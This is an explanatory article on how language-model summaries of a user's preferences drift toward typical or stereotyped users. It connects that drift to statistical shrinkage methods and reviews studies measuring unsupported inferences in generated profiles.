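# How language-model summaries of a person's preferences lean toward the typical user

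## What happens when a language model summarises a person's preferences?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it writes what people in general rate well. But one user may want two sentences where another wants two pages. Personalisation means adapting the model's output to the individual user. To do this, a system needs a record of what each person has chosen, rated, written or answered, which is called the person's history.

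A system can give the model a person's whole history with every request, but many systems work in two steps instead. First, a language model, the summariser, reads the history and writes a profile, which is a short text describing the person's preferences. Then a language model, the reader, receives the profile with a new request and either answers the request or predicts which of several options the person would pick. The reader normally doesn't see the history. Profiles are attractive partly because the person can read and correct them, and partly because any language model can take them as input. By contrast, the older practice of storing a user as a list of numbers ties the record to the model that produced it, as Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*.

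### Four choices and a profile

Take an invented user, Ana. She has put four questions to an assistant, and each time the assistant offered her a short answer and a long one. She took the short answer on converting an oven temperature, on a spreadsheet formula and on the difference between two train tickets. She took the long one on how vaccines work. From these four choices a summariser might write:

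> Ana prefers short, direct answers. She welcomes more detail when a subject is complicated. She likes clear structure and practical examples. She is probably a busy professional.

Ana's choices support little of this summary, though all of it sounds plausible. The sentence about short answers has the most support, because she chose the short answer three times out of four. But someone choosing by coin toss would pick the short answer at least three times out of four with probability 5/16, or nearly one time in three. The sentence about complicated subjects is based on a single choice, which Ana may have made because she cares about medicine or because the short answer on vaccines was bad. The summariser has to assume that people want more on harder topics to get from one long answer to "complicated subjects". The record doesn't mention her job, and if the short and long answers had the same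 structure and the same share of examples, her choices are no evidence about structure or examples either.

Ana's profile marks uncertainty only with the word "probably", but a system can record how strongly the evidence supports each statement. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that gives a confidence score to every statement it infers about a user. If a user repeatedly searches for Colorado hiking trails and visits outdoor shops, the system has high confidence that the user likes the outdoors. It gives a score of 0.4 to the inference that a user needs to buy or rent a suit, because nothing in the record says so directly.

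Now Ana asks how to prepare for a job interview. A model that follows the profile will write a short answer with headings and practical examples, pitched at someone in mid-career. Three of those four features come from sentences that her choices don't support. Her history doesn't show whether this hurts her. If she likes practical examples, as many people do, that guess improves her answer, but if they bore her, the answer suits her less well. Such guesses are hard to avoid when a model has little information about a person. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), for example, uses test personas that reveal three facts and leave twelve attributes unmentioned, so a model that personalises much has to go beyond what it was told.

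### A working system

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), short for "Personalizing LLMs via Optimized Natural Language Preference Inference", builds the two steps into one system. For user $i$, the summariser $f$ turns the available signals $s_i$ into a profile $z_i = f(s_i)$, and the reader $g$ turns a new prompt $x$ and the profile into a response $y = g(x, z_i)$. All users share the same summariser and reader, so only the profile differs from one person to the next. The summariser writes each profile once, before anyone knows the next prompt, on the assumption that the person's preferences are fairly stable.

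In two of their datasets the history is as small as Ana's, with four pairs of responses, each containing one the user preferred and one the user rejected. One of the two, ELIX, contains explanations of scientific topics for five levels of education, from a child in elementary school to an expert. The summariser isn't told the user's level and has to infer it from the pairs. Its instructions call for a concise summary that should "generalize beyond the specific examples". That is a reasonable aim for a profile, but four pairs don't determine how to generalise, so the summariser has to rely partly on something other than the pairs.

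Chen and colleagues then train the summariser while holding the reader fixed. For each user the summariser produces eight candidate profiles. Each candidate earns a reward according to how well it helps the reader with a choice by the same user, in which the user preferred response $y_c$ to response $y_r$:

$$\text{reward} = \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, z_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x, z_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

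Here $\pi$ is the probability the reader gives a response when it has the profile, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a fixed reference model gives the same response without the profile, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The reward rises when the profile makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning trains the summariser to write higher-scoring kinds of profile more often, and a penalty discourages it from moving far from how it wrote before training. An optional later stage also trains the reader.

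Chen and colleagues show that the average loss (the reward with its sign reversed) equals the reader's prediction error, plus a constant, minus the information the profile adds to the prompt about the user's choice. A text that is the same for every user adds no such information, but it can still lower the loss by helping the reader predict what people choose on average, which reduces the prediction error. Training therefore favours a profile that improves the reader's predictions, whether it does so by describing this user or people in general.

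Two sample profiles in Chen and colleagues' paper show what a summariser may write when it makes little use of the evidence. For a user whose hidden description was a child in elementary school, the summariser wrote before training that the user preferred formal and structured language. After training, it mentioned simple definitions and child-centric language. For a fifty-year-old Romanian civil engineer, represented by eight pairs on scattered topics, the trained summariser produced a first-person list of things an assistant can do and did not mention him at all. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the penalty term, which pulls the text back toward the original model's habits when the reward gives little guidance. These are single examples, and the list of assistant skills reflects the model's default way of writing more than an assumption about engineers.

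### Priors, defaults and averages

A prior is an assumption about a person made before seeing any evidence about them. Two possible priors are easy to confuse. The population mean is the true average preference in the group the system serves. The model default is the set of preferences a language model attributes to a user when it has no information about them. Suppose the users of Ana's assistant take the short answer 40 times in 100 on average, but a model with no information about them writes as though the figure were 25. The population mean for length is then 40, and the model default is 25. The further training on people's ratings gives some reason to expect the default to lie near an average, but that average would be over the raters, who may not resemble the users.

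In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how close models' default answers come to those of real people. They gave seven models 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, without any information about the respondent. They ran each model twenty times to find its usual answers, then correlated these with the answers of 1,000 real respondents across the 55 questions. The correlation reaches 1 when a model's answers rise and fall exactly as the person's do. Averaged over respondents, it ranged from 0.336 for Llama-3.1-70B to 0.599 for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5.1 at 0.584. A larger model did not mean a better default, as the smaller Llama reached 0.510. The test covered values, not preferences about how a model answers, and no model wrote a profile. A correlation also doesn't show whether a model's answers are too high or too low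 overall. Still, the results show that defaults differ a good deal between models, and that nobody should assume a model's default matches the population mean without checking.

A person is atypical if their true preferences are far from the common value in use, and typical if they are close to it. Whether someone counts as typical therefore depends on which common value is used. A user who takes the short answer 40 times in 100 is exactly typical by the population mean above, but rather less typical by the model default. It also depends on the preference, since Ana could be unusual in her taste for brevity and ordinary in everything else.

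Both the summariser and the reader have a prior. The summariser's prior can enter the profile as sentences, which Ana could at least find and strike out, but the reader's prior acts on whatever the profile leaves open. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) gives a glimpse of the reader's prior. In one condition, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 had to pick which of four responses fitted an invented user without seeing any conversation. On thirty questions where the user's preference ran against stereotype, each model picked the right response once, while random guessing would get seven or eight right. Something other than evidence about the user was therefore steering the choices. Stereotypes alone do not explain the misses, because the models also scored below chance on preferences that matched the stereotype (five out of thirty each), and the wording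 of the wrong options may have contributed.

Asking a model directly about a user may also fail to reveal its expectations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined conversations in which users mentioned things stereotypically linked to a social group but never stated which group they belonged to. When asked about the user, the models named that group in at most 2% of answers, yet their internal representations of the user had shifted significantly. Deleting every unsupported sentence from a profile would therefore not remove the expectations of the model that reads it.

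### Why a profile can beat the history behind it

The profile contains no evidence about the person that the history lacks. Information theory has an exact form of this. Write $\theta$ for the person's true preferences, $H$ for the history and $Z$ for a profile that the summariser wrote from the history alone. Then

$$I(\theta; Z) \le I(\theta; H)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Summarising can lose information about Ana and can never create any. A perfect reader, one that knew how preferences vary among people and drew every correct conclusion from the record, would do at least as well with the history as with the profile.

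Language models sometimes do better when they read a summary of a person's preferences instead of the raw history. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as the reader throughout. The reader averaged 72.1 over nine benchmarks with summaries written by the same model without special training, against 59.0 with the raw history. Summaries gave higher scores on seven of the nine benchmarks, but three of those seven, including the two with the largest margins, come from a single dataset, so the count somewhat overstates the advantage. Summaries gave clearly lower scores on film recommendation (75.1 against 88.6) and on PersonaMem, a test built on dialogues (54.4 against 61.4). Other readers gain less. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark of personalised choice among items, found modest gains for GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 when extracted preferences replaced the raw history,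 and no change for GPT-5.2.

The history already contains the information about the person, so any gain from summarising it must come from the reader's failure to use that information fully or from information the summariser draws from elsewhere. Another result from Liu and colleagues supports the first explanation, because it shows that a model can learn to use the evidence in a raw history. A copy of Qwen3-8B that they trained to predict choices directly from raw histories scored 97.9 on film recommendation, well above any reader working from a summary.

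There are three possible explanations, and all of them can be true at once. One is that a profile is short and leaves out noise. Hayashi and Shin tested how much noise lowers accuracy, using histories that averaged about 157,000 characters. When they gave the models only the passage that revealed the relevant preference, about 1% of the text, accuracy rose by 15.6 points for both models, from 43.3% to 58.9% for GPT-5.6-terra and from 54.4% to 70.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Irrelevant text clearly lowers accuracy, but the benchmark's annotations identified that passage with the question known, and a summariser doesn't have the question. Summaries of about 8,000 characters did no better overall than the full history (43.3% and 50.0%). Noise can also explain little when the history is as short as Ana's.

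Explicit reasoning may also explain some of the summaries' advantage. To write a profile, a summariser has to compare the person's choices, look for what they have in common and state a conclusion. A reader that answers directly from the history may skip these steps. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the summariser reasoned at length before writing, while the reader used a mode without such reasoning. The comparison did not include a raw-history reader in the reasoning mode, which would have helped to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of summarising.

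The remaining explanation is that the summariser adds expectations about people, and for many people those expectations are right. Statisticians deliberately do something similar, called shrinkage, when they move a noisy estimate for one individual part of the way toward a common value. If this is what happens in a profile, summaries should mainly help typical people and leave atypical people worse off. Hayashi and Shin found a similar split. On preferences that matched the stereotype, both models scored 66.7% with the 8,000-character summaries, compared with 46.7% and 53.3% with the full history. On preferences that ran against it, they scored 36.7% and 33.3% with the summaries, compared with 46.7% and 56.7% with the full history.

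This result is only suggestive, and Hayashi and Shin treat it that way. There were thirty questions of each kind, and they made the breakdown only after seeing their main results. The summariser may also be leaving details out rather than adding conventional ones. In one example, a user prefers modern skincare to traditional remedies, but the summary focuses on the user's interest in art and never mentions this preference. The reader then has to fill the gap with a conventional guess based on the user's background. The reader's prior assumptions would therefore produce the same split in scores.

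## When does pulling an estimate toward the average reduce error?

Pulling an estimate toward the average (shrinkage) makes it match a person's record less closely but removes some of the noise in a short record. Whether this reduces error depends on how noisy the record is and how much people differ. Statisticians have worked out the answer exactly for preferences that a single number can express.

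### One preference on one scale

Suppose users of an assistant sometimes indicate how long an answer should have been, with higher numbers meaning longer. Let $\theta$ be the length that one user really prefers. Across users, $\theta$ follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with population mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, which measures how much users differ from one another.

A single observation doesn't reveal $\theta$ exactly, since it also depends on the topic, the quality of the answer and the user's mood. It equals $\theta$ plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ observations from the same user, some of the noise cancels, and their average $\bar{y}$ has noise variance $s = \sigma^2/n$. The estimate of $\theta$ with the lowest average squared error is then

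$$\hat{\theta} = B\mu + (1-B)\bar{y}, \qquad B = \frac{s}{s+\tau^2}$$

where $B$ is the shrinkage weight. The observed averages of different users vary for two reasons, noise and real differences, so their variance is $s + \tau^2$. $B$ is the share of that variance that comes from noise. More observations make $s$ smaller while $\tau^2$ stays the same, so $B$ falls toward 0 and the estimate relies more and more on the user's own record. $B$ is also lower in a population whose members differ more, because there the mean is a poorer guess about any one of them.

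To see where the formula comes from, give the mean any weight $w$ and work out the squared error, averaged over users and over the noise. It is

$$w^2\tau^2 + (1-w)^2 s$$

The $\tau^2$ term is the error from treating a user as more average than they are, and the $s$ term is the remaining noise. At $w = 0$ the error is $s$. Raising $w$ slightly reduces the noise term more than it increases the $\tau^2$ term, which grows with the square of $w$. A little shrinkage toward the population mean therefore always lowers average error if there is any noise. Average error is lowest at $w = B$, where it equals $(1-B)s$.

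If $\mu = 0$, $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, a user whose four observations average 2 has $s = 4/4 = 1$ and $B = 1/(1+1) = 0.5$, so the estimate is 1. Across all users with four observations, pulling the estimates toward the average reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.5. With forty observations and the same average, $s$ is 0.1, $B$ is about 0.09, and the estimate is 1.82. Across all users with forty observations, the average squared error falls only from 0.1 to 0.091.

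| Observations | Weight on the mean ($B$) | Estimate when $\bar{y} = 2$ | Average squared error of $\bar{y}$ | Average squared error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.43 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 1.82 | 0.1 | 0.091 |

Moving a user from 2 to 1 makes sense, even though the noise was as likely to push the average down as up, because many more users are near 1 than near 3. In this population the bell curve is about 55 times as high at 1 as at 3, so an average of 2 is far more likely to come from a user at 1 with upward noise than from a user at 3 with equally large downward noise.

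### The wrong weight and the wrong centre

From the expression above, shrinkage gives a lower average error than $\bar{y}$ alone only if the weight on the mean is below $2B$; a larger weight raises the error. In the example, this limit is 1 for users with four observations and 0.18 for users with forty. A method that always gave the mean half the weight would halve the error for users with four observations but nearly triple it for users with forty, from 0.1 to 0.275.

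The common value may also be wrong, as when a model default differs from the population mean. If it lies a distance $d$ from $\mu$, the error that shrinkage adds depends on $\tau^2 + d^2$ instead of $\tau^2$. Suppose the common value is 2 units too high. With four observations, giving it a weight of one half raises average error from 1 to 1.5. A weight of one sixth, the best for this common value, lowers average error to 0.83. A misplaced common value can still reduce average error if the method gives it less weight.

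### Learning about the population from other people

A system usually knows neither $\mu$ nor $\tau^2$. In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Robbins considered an estimation problem that recurs with a new unknown value each time, always from the same population. The earlier true values would show what the population looks like, but usually only noisy observations of them are available. Robbins showed that these observations can be enough. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from data, then combines it with each person's evidence by Bayes' rule.

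In the normal model, the mean of all users' observed averages estimates $\mu$, and the scatter of each user's own observations gives an estimate of $s$. Subtracting $s$ from the variance of the observed averages gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. For example, if many users have four observations each, their averages have variance 2, and $s$ is 1, then $\tau^2$ is about 1.

Robbins also found cases where nobody has to assume a bell curve. One of them concerns counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a steady rate. For a person with count $x$, the estimated rate is

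$$(x+1)\times\frac{\text{number of people with count } x+1}{\text{number of people with count } x}$$

Suppose in one week 2,700 users never ask for a shorter answer, 900 ask once, 300 ask twice, 100 ask three times and a few ask more often. The estimated weekly rate for someone who asked twice is $3 \times 100/300 = 1$, which is half that person's count and about twice the average over all users. The pull toward the average comes entirely from the other users' counts.

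### The James–Stein result

Empirical Bayes justifies shrinking estimates toward the average if the people come from one population. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved the more surprising result that, even when several quantities are unrelated, they can be estimated better than by using each one's own observation. In 1961, James and Stein gave a simple formula for doing this.

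*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter by Bradley Efron, presents the version that shrinks toward the group's own average. Take $N$ people whose observed averages $\bar{y}_i$ all have the same known noise variance $s$, and let $m$ be the mean of those averages. The estimate for person $i$ is

$$\hat{\theta}_i = m + (1-\hat{B})(\bar{y}_i - m), \qquad \hat{B} = \frac{(N-3)\,s}{\sum_i (\bar{y}_i - m)^2}$$

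With at least four people, these estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. The proof requires independent, normally distributed noise, but the true values need not come from a common population or even concern the same subject.

Noise tends to spread the observed averages further apart than the true values, adding an expected $(N-1)s$ to the sum of squared distances from the mean. Nobody can tell which observations the noise pushed outward, but the set as a whole is probably too spread out, and moving every estimate inward corrects for this. The weight $\hat{B}$ depends on the observed spread. It is large when the averages lie close together, because their differences could be mostly noise, and small when they lie far apart, because they must then reflect real differences.

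The data-based weight also protects against a badly chosen centre. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) describes how each estimate can be moved toward any initial guess. With 18 people and a noise variance of 1, using the observations alone gives an expected total error of 18. If every guess is exactly right, shrinkage cuts this to 2. If every guess is off by ten units, the expected total is still no higher than about 17.9, because the large distances between guesses and observations make the weight on the guesses tiny. A fixed weight of one half would give an expected total of more than 400 in that case.

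Estimating the weight adds a little error. With ten people, a known centre, and real differences as large as the noise, the James–Stein estimates have 20% more expected error than estimates that use the true $\tau^2$. With 100 people, they have 2% more.

However, the guarantee applies to the total error, not to each person's. The total falls as long as the improvements outweigh the losses, so some people can end up with worse estimates. The formula makes this likely for someone whose true value is far from the rest. An operator who wants the lowest average error across all users can still rely on the theorem.

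### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 major-league baseball players from the 1970 season. A batting average is the share of official attempts, or at-bats, in which a player gets a hit. The task was to predict each player's average over the rest of the season from his first 45 at-bats. Chance alone gives an average over 45 at-bats a standard deviation of about 0.066, which is large compared with the group's average of 0.265, so the obvious prediction, the player's average to date, can be far off.

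The early averages ranged from 0.156 to 0.400. The formula gave the group's average a weight of 0.791 and each player's own average the remaining 0.209, which amounts to treating about four fifths of the observed variation as luck. Over the rest of the season the averages ranged only from 0.200 to 0.346, as one would expect if luck had exaggerated the early differences.

Total squared error fell from 17.56 with the players' own early averages to 5.01 with the shrunken ones. Efron and Morris computed these figures on a transformed scale that gives every player a noise variance of about 1. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson started at 0.178 and went on to hit 0.316, and shrinkage raised his estimate to 0.244. Roberto Clemente, one of the three exceptions, started at 0.400 and went on to hit 0.346. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to 0.290, which was slightly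 further off than his early average.

Efron and Morris tested only eighteen players in one season, but they didn't choose the players to favor shrinkage. They included Clemente because he was known to be exceptionally good, a situation in which they expected shrinkage to work less well. A later and broader study, *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, supports their finding that a player's current average predicts poorly on its own. It was the poorest predictor in every situation the study examined.

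### People with records of different lengths

The baseball players all had the same number of at-bats, but one user of an assistant may have four recorded choices and another four hundred. Each person therefore needs a separate weight, $B_i = s_i/(s_i+\tau^2)$, where $s_i$ is the noise variance of that person's average.

Efron and Morris show the effect with data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29.3% above what the ages of its residents would predict. That figure had a standard error of 30.4 percentage points, so the method gave the common value a weight of 0.88. This lowered the estimate to 3.5% above the prediction and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The next city had an observed rate 21.4% above the prediction but a standard error of only 3.9 points, so the method gave the common value a weight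 of 0.10 and lowered the estimate only to 19.2%.

Individual weights therefore change the order of people as well as the distances between them. A preference that seems extreme after three choices should move much further toward the average than a slightly less extreme one based on three hundred.

### Several preferences at once

Marketing researchers have long used shrinkage to estimate consumers' tastes from short purchase records. Their method, hierarchical Bayes, estimates each consumer's tastes together with the distribution of tastes in the population. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) credits Lenk and colleagues with establishing this approach in 1996 for surveys in which people choose between hypothetical products. The surveys were too short to estimate a person's tastes from their answers alone, but pooling everyone's answers through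 a common prior made individual estimates possible.

A consumer has several tastes, such as sensitivity to price and attachment to a brand, so the shrinkage weight becomes a matrix:

$$\mathbf{B}_i = \left(\mathbf{I} + \boldsymbol{\Sigma}\,\mathbf{X}_i'\mathbf{X}_i/\sigma^2\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\mathbf{X}_i$ lists the features of the products that consumer $i$ faced, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes how tastes vary and correlate across the population. $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. For one taste observed $n$ times, the formula reduces to $s/(s+\tau^2)$. The formula is exact for measurements with normally distributed noise and approximate for choices between products.

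Because $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ records which tastes go together, evidence about one preference can improve an estimate of another. Suppose that preferences for short answers and for headings each have mean 0 and variance 1 among users, with a correlation of 0.6. If a user's choices put the estimate for short answers at 1, the best estimate for headings is 0.6, even if the record contains nothing about headings. With four observations of the preference for short answers, as in the earlier example, this inference lowers the average squared error for headings from 1 to 0.82. A statement about headings in a profile could therefore be a sound inference even without direct evidence, but only if the two preferences are correlated among users. Inferring one from the other when they are uncorrelated would add error.

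Liu and Zhang applied hierarchical Bayes to the yogurt purchases of 98 shoppers, each choosing among four brands. The data covered brands, prices, advertising and past choices, with no verbal descriptions of the shoppers. They held back each shopper's last three purchases and predicted them from the earlier ones. A model that assumed all shoppers had the same tastes predicted the right brand 47.6% of the time, and hierarchical Bayes did so 74.5% of the time. Much of this gap may come from using each shopper's own purchases rather than from pulling estimates toward the average, because the comparison didn't include a conventional choice model fitted to each shopper alone.

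Accuracy rose with the length of the record, from 62.4% for shoppers with 5 to 10 purchases to 94.9% for those with more than 40. The formula predicts a rise, although frequent buyers may also have steadier habits.

Liu and Zhang were mainly interested in a prior from a different source. They tested TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data. Its developers trained it on large numbers of synthetic datasets, which gave it general expectations about new data. Their best version was also given all the shoppers' purchases, labelled by person, and was right 77.2% of the time overall. For shoppers with 5 to 10 purchases, however, it was right only 57.0% of the time, against 62.4% for hierarchical Bayes. A prior matters most when there are few purchases to learn from, so this could mean that expectations estimated from the same shoppers worked better than expectations formed elsewhere. But the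 difference is only five of the group's 93 held-out purchases.

### Shrinkage on preference ratings

A recent application comes closer to the preferences that matter to an assistant. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used the ratings of 1,394 people who had scored language-model answers from 0 to 100 in PRISM, a public collection of ratings from 75 countries. The starting point was a reward model, a program trained on everyone's preferences together to score how much people will like an answer. People use a rating scale differently. One person may give most answers 80 and another may give most of them 50, and some spread their ratings out more than others. Raj therefore converted the reward model's score $r$ into a predicted rating with a straight line for each person:

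$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j r + \beta_j$$

The offset $\beta_j$ reflects how generously person $j$ rates, and the slope $\alpha_j$ reflects how strongly their ratings respond to the score. The method estimates both from the person's own ratings and shrinks each toward the population value, more strongly for people with few ratings. As in the baseball example, the method uses only numbers, here ratings and scores, and no language model writes or reads a profile.

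Raj compared shrinkage with one common line for everybody and with a separate line for each person, testing all three on ratings left out of the fitting. The root-mean-square error was 25.52 points with the common line, 23.73 with separate lines and 23.33 with shrinkage. Relative to the common line, separate lines reduced error by 7.02% and shrinkage reduced it by 8.58%. Most of the improvement came from fitting a line to each person. Shrinkage added a smaller gain, but it beat separate lines for 77.3% of users. Compared with the common line, shrinkage reduced error for 71.9% of users and increased it for 28.1%.

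Shrinkage did worse than the common line with about three ratings per person, but better with five or more. Separate lines needed twenty to match the common line. In the normal model, shrinkage with the right weight has a lower average error than either the common line or separate lines, so its higher error at three ratings suggests that the estimated weights were poor or that the model didn't fit.

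The form of the data matters too. For four collections of continuous ratings, a formula based on the normal model predicted the gain to within 0.2 percentage points. For MultiPref, which records preferences on a five-point scale, the formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%.

Predicting someone's ratings with less error also doesn't necessarily mean knowing better what they like. Shrinking only the offsets gave a gain of 7.46%, most of the full 8.58%, and Raj found that the offset gain appears even when the reward model's scores are shuffled so that they carry no information about the answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing how generously each person rates. A straight line with a positive slope also keeps the answers in the same order as the reward model's scores. Raj found that the predictions put the preferred of two answers first 68.34% of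 the time, both with and without shrinkage.

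## What does the summariser add that the person never showed?

Shrinkage formulas pull an estimate toward a common value, which is a number anyone can look up. In a written profile, the common value takes the form of statements about a person's tastes, habits and circumstances, mixed in with statements that the record supports. Researchers find the unsupported statements by comparing what a model writes about someone with what that person revealed.

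### Three facts and six requests

MirageBench, the benchmark in *The Personalization Mirage*, makes this comparison for 150 invented people, who each reveal three facts in first-person statements. Alex Chen, for example, mentions a job as a software engineer in Seattle, a rock-climbing trip and a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The model then writes Alex a dating profile, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, writes a letter of recommendation, chooses a $100 birthday gift, describes Alex's home and guesses what stresses Alex most. It works from the three statements without an intermediate profile, and is told to be specific and personalised.

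A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted every claim about the user from the answers and put each into one of four categories. A grounded claim restates something the user said, such as that Alex enjoys rock climbing. A reasonable claim adds one common-sense inference, such as that someone watching anime at four in the morning might be a night owl. A stereotyped claim relies on an association with a group, such as that a software engineer has a modern, functional apartment. A fabricated claim has no basis in the user's statements, such as that Alex hopes to meet someone with a passion for adventure. The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are stereotyped or fabricated. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed 95.0% of the time on whether a claim was stereotyped or fabricated.

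The 12 models made 143,616 claims. On average, 25.9% were grounded, 32.5% reasonable, 10.5% stereotyped and 31.1% fabricated. The table gives each model's over-inference rate in percent, for all personas and for three groups of 50 personas: those who fit common associations with their occupation or background, those who defy them, and those with no marked relation to them.

| Model | All | Stereotypical | Counter-stereotypical | Neutral |
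|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 51.1 | 44.7 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 45.4 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.1 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 44.6 | 47.8 | 39.9 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 44.5 | 47.2 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 43.1 | 45.9 | 38.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 41.1 | 44.8 | 34.3 | 44.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2 | 43.9 | 34.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 | 42.2 | 33.5 | 40.3 |
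| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.6 | 39.2 | 35.2 | 38.4 |
| Claude-Opus-4-6 | 35.4 | 38.8 | 31.2 | 36.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 35.1 | 38.5 | 28.8 | 38.2 |

Over-inference depended more on the request than on the choice of model. It averaged 27.0% for the birthday gift, which a model can choose from a stated hobby, and 57.8% for the description of the home, which the user had said nothing about. In the letters of recommendation, 40.4% of claims were fabricated but only 7.8% were stereotyped. Such letters usually praise leadership and achievements, so the models added both. Preference profiles have conventions too, so the sentence about clear structure and practical examples in Ana's profile may come as much from what such profiles usually contain as from any assumption about her.

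The models can draw more cautious inferences when the request is different. When they were asked only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge marked just 0.7% to 4.6% of their claims as incorrect. This isn't quite the same measure, since a claim can lack support without being incorrect, but the gap is large. Asking a model to check its own answer afterwards helped less reliably. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inferences, while the judge classed 48.7% that way.

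### An occupation or a hobby changes the default

All 12 models over-inferred less about counter-stereotypical people (37.0% against 44.8% overall), and stereotyped claims account for 5.1 points of that 7.8-point difference. This suggests that models don't fill every gap with one universal average, because the rate would then vary little with the kind of person described. One counter-stereotypical persona is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts 500 pounds, and few stereotypes fit all of that. The lower rate doesn't mean that the models described such people more accurately, because it counts unsupported claims, which may still be true.

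So the default depends on cues. Ana's question about a spreadsheet formula could be enough to make the default an office worker and add the phrase "busy professional" to her summary. Using cues can be reasonable. Efron and Morris compared each Salvadoran city with the rate predicted from its residents' ages, instead of using one common value for every city. But they estimated the effect of age from data, whereas a language model's associations may be out of date, exaggerated or false.

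A cue can influence a model even when it conflicts with what users say about themselves. In one experiment in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated users first stated their age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Over the next six rounds, they asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to a different group. For example, a man might ask for advice on clothing design. The researchers ran 250 of these conversations for each pair of groups, with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

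The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a category from a model's internal activity, to see which group each model associated with the user. With Gemma, stereotypes outweighed the stated identity for non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. For these users, the probe picked the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of readings and the stated group in 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama mostly kept the stated identity, but on gender the probe picked the wrong group up to 38.6% of the time.

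These figures describe the probe's output, and the probe had learned only from users' introductions, some with a stated group and some without. Late in a conversation about miso soup, it may respond partly to the topic rather than to the model's view of the user. Gemma's probe also became more erratic during neutral conversations, which makes its readings less trustworthy. Still, some of the effect reached the text. When users asked for advice or a story in which their gender mattered, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. The conversations followed templates, the stereotypes were largely American, and all three models are small by current standards. The experiment shows how a cue can override a user's statement inside a model, but no model wrote a profile, so it doesn't measure how often the error would appear in a summary.

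The same cue doesn't always lead to the same addition. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes how a model expanded bare lists of facts into full portraits. The model connected facts that had seemed unrelated, linking a man's divorce and solitary life to longer working hours. It gave a divorced woman a close circle of friends in one version but not necessarily in another. The prior is therefore better thought of as a range of likely additions, with each profile containing one draw from that range.

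### The additions lean in particular directions

Models show some of the same tendencies when describing many kinds of people. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six open models create about a million personas for simulated surveys. They started with age, sex, race and state from US census data and let the models add progressively more: first income and occupation, then political affiliation and leisure preferences, and finally a free description. The more a model added, the more positive and subjective the text became.

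The added text also changed the answers a reader gave on the personas' behalf. With Llama 3.1 70B as both writer and reader, simulated votes in the 2024 presidential election came closest to the real result when the personas contained only census facts. When the personas had the most model-written text, every state voted Democratic. Personas with more added text also chose environmentally friendly cars over cheaper ones, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers for those questions, so only the direction of the change is known. But the reader and the questions stayed the same while the descriptions changed, which is good evidence that the added text caused the shift.

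A positive tone appears in other work too. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) found that model-written responses used words such as "harmony" and "support" more often than real people did, and words such as "corruption" and "failure" less often.

Neither study gave the model a person's history. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025), by contrast, models described people's musical taste from their listening records, and the listeners rated the profiles. They preferred profiles based on their own listening to random ones, so the profiles did carry individual information. But the ratings also depended on which model wrote the profile (p = 0.006), with Llama's scoring highest. The period of listening covered made no significant difference.

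### How much models add to real histories

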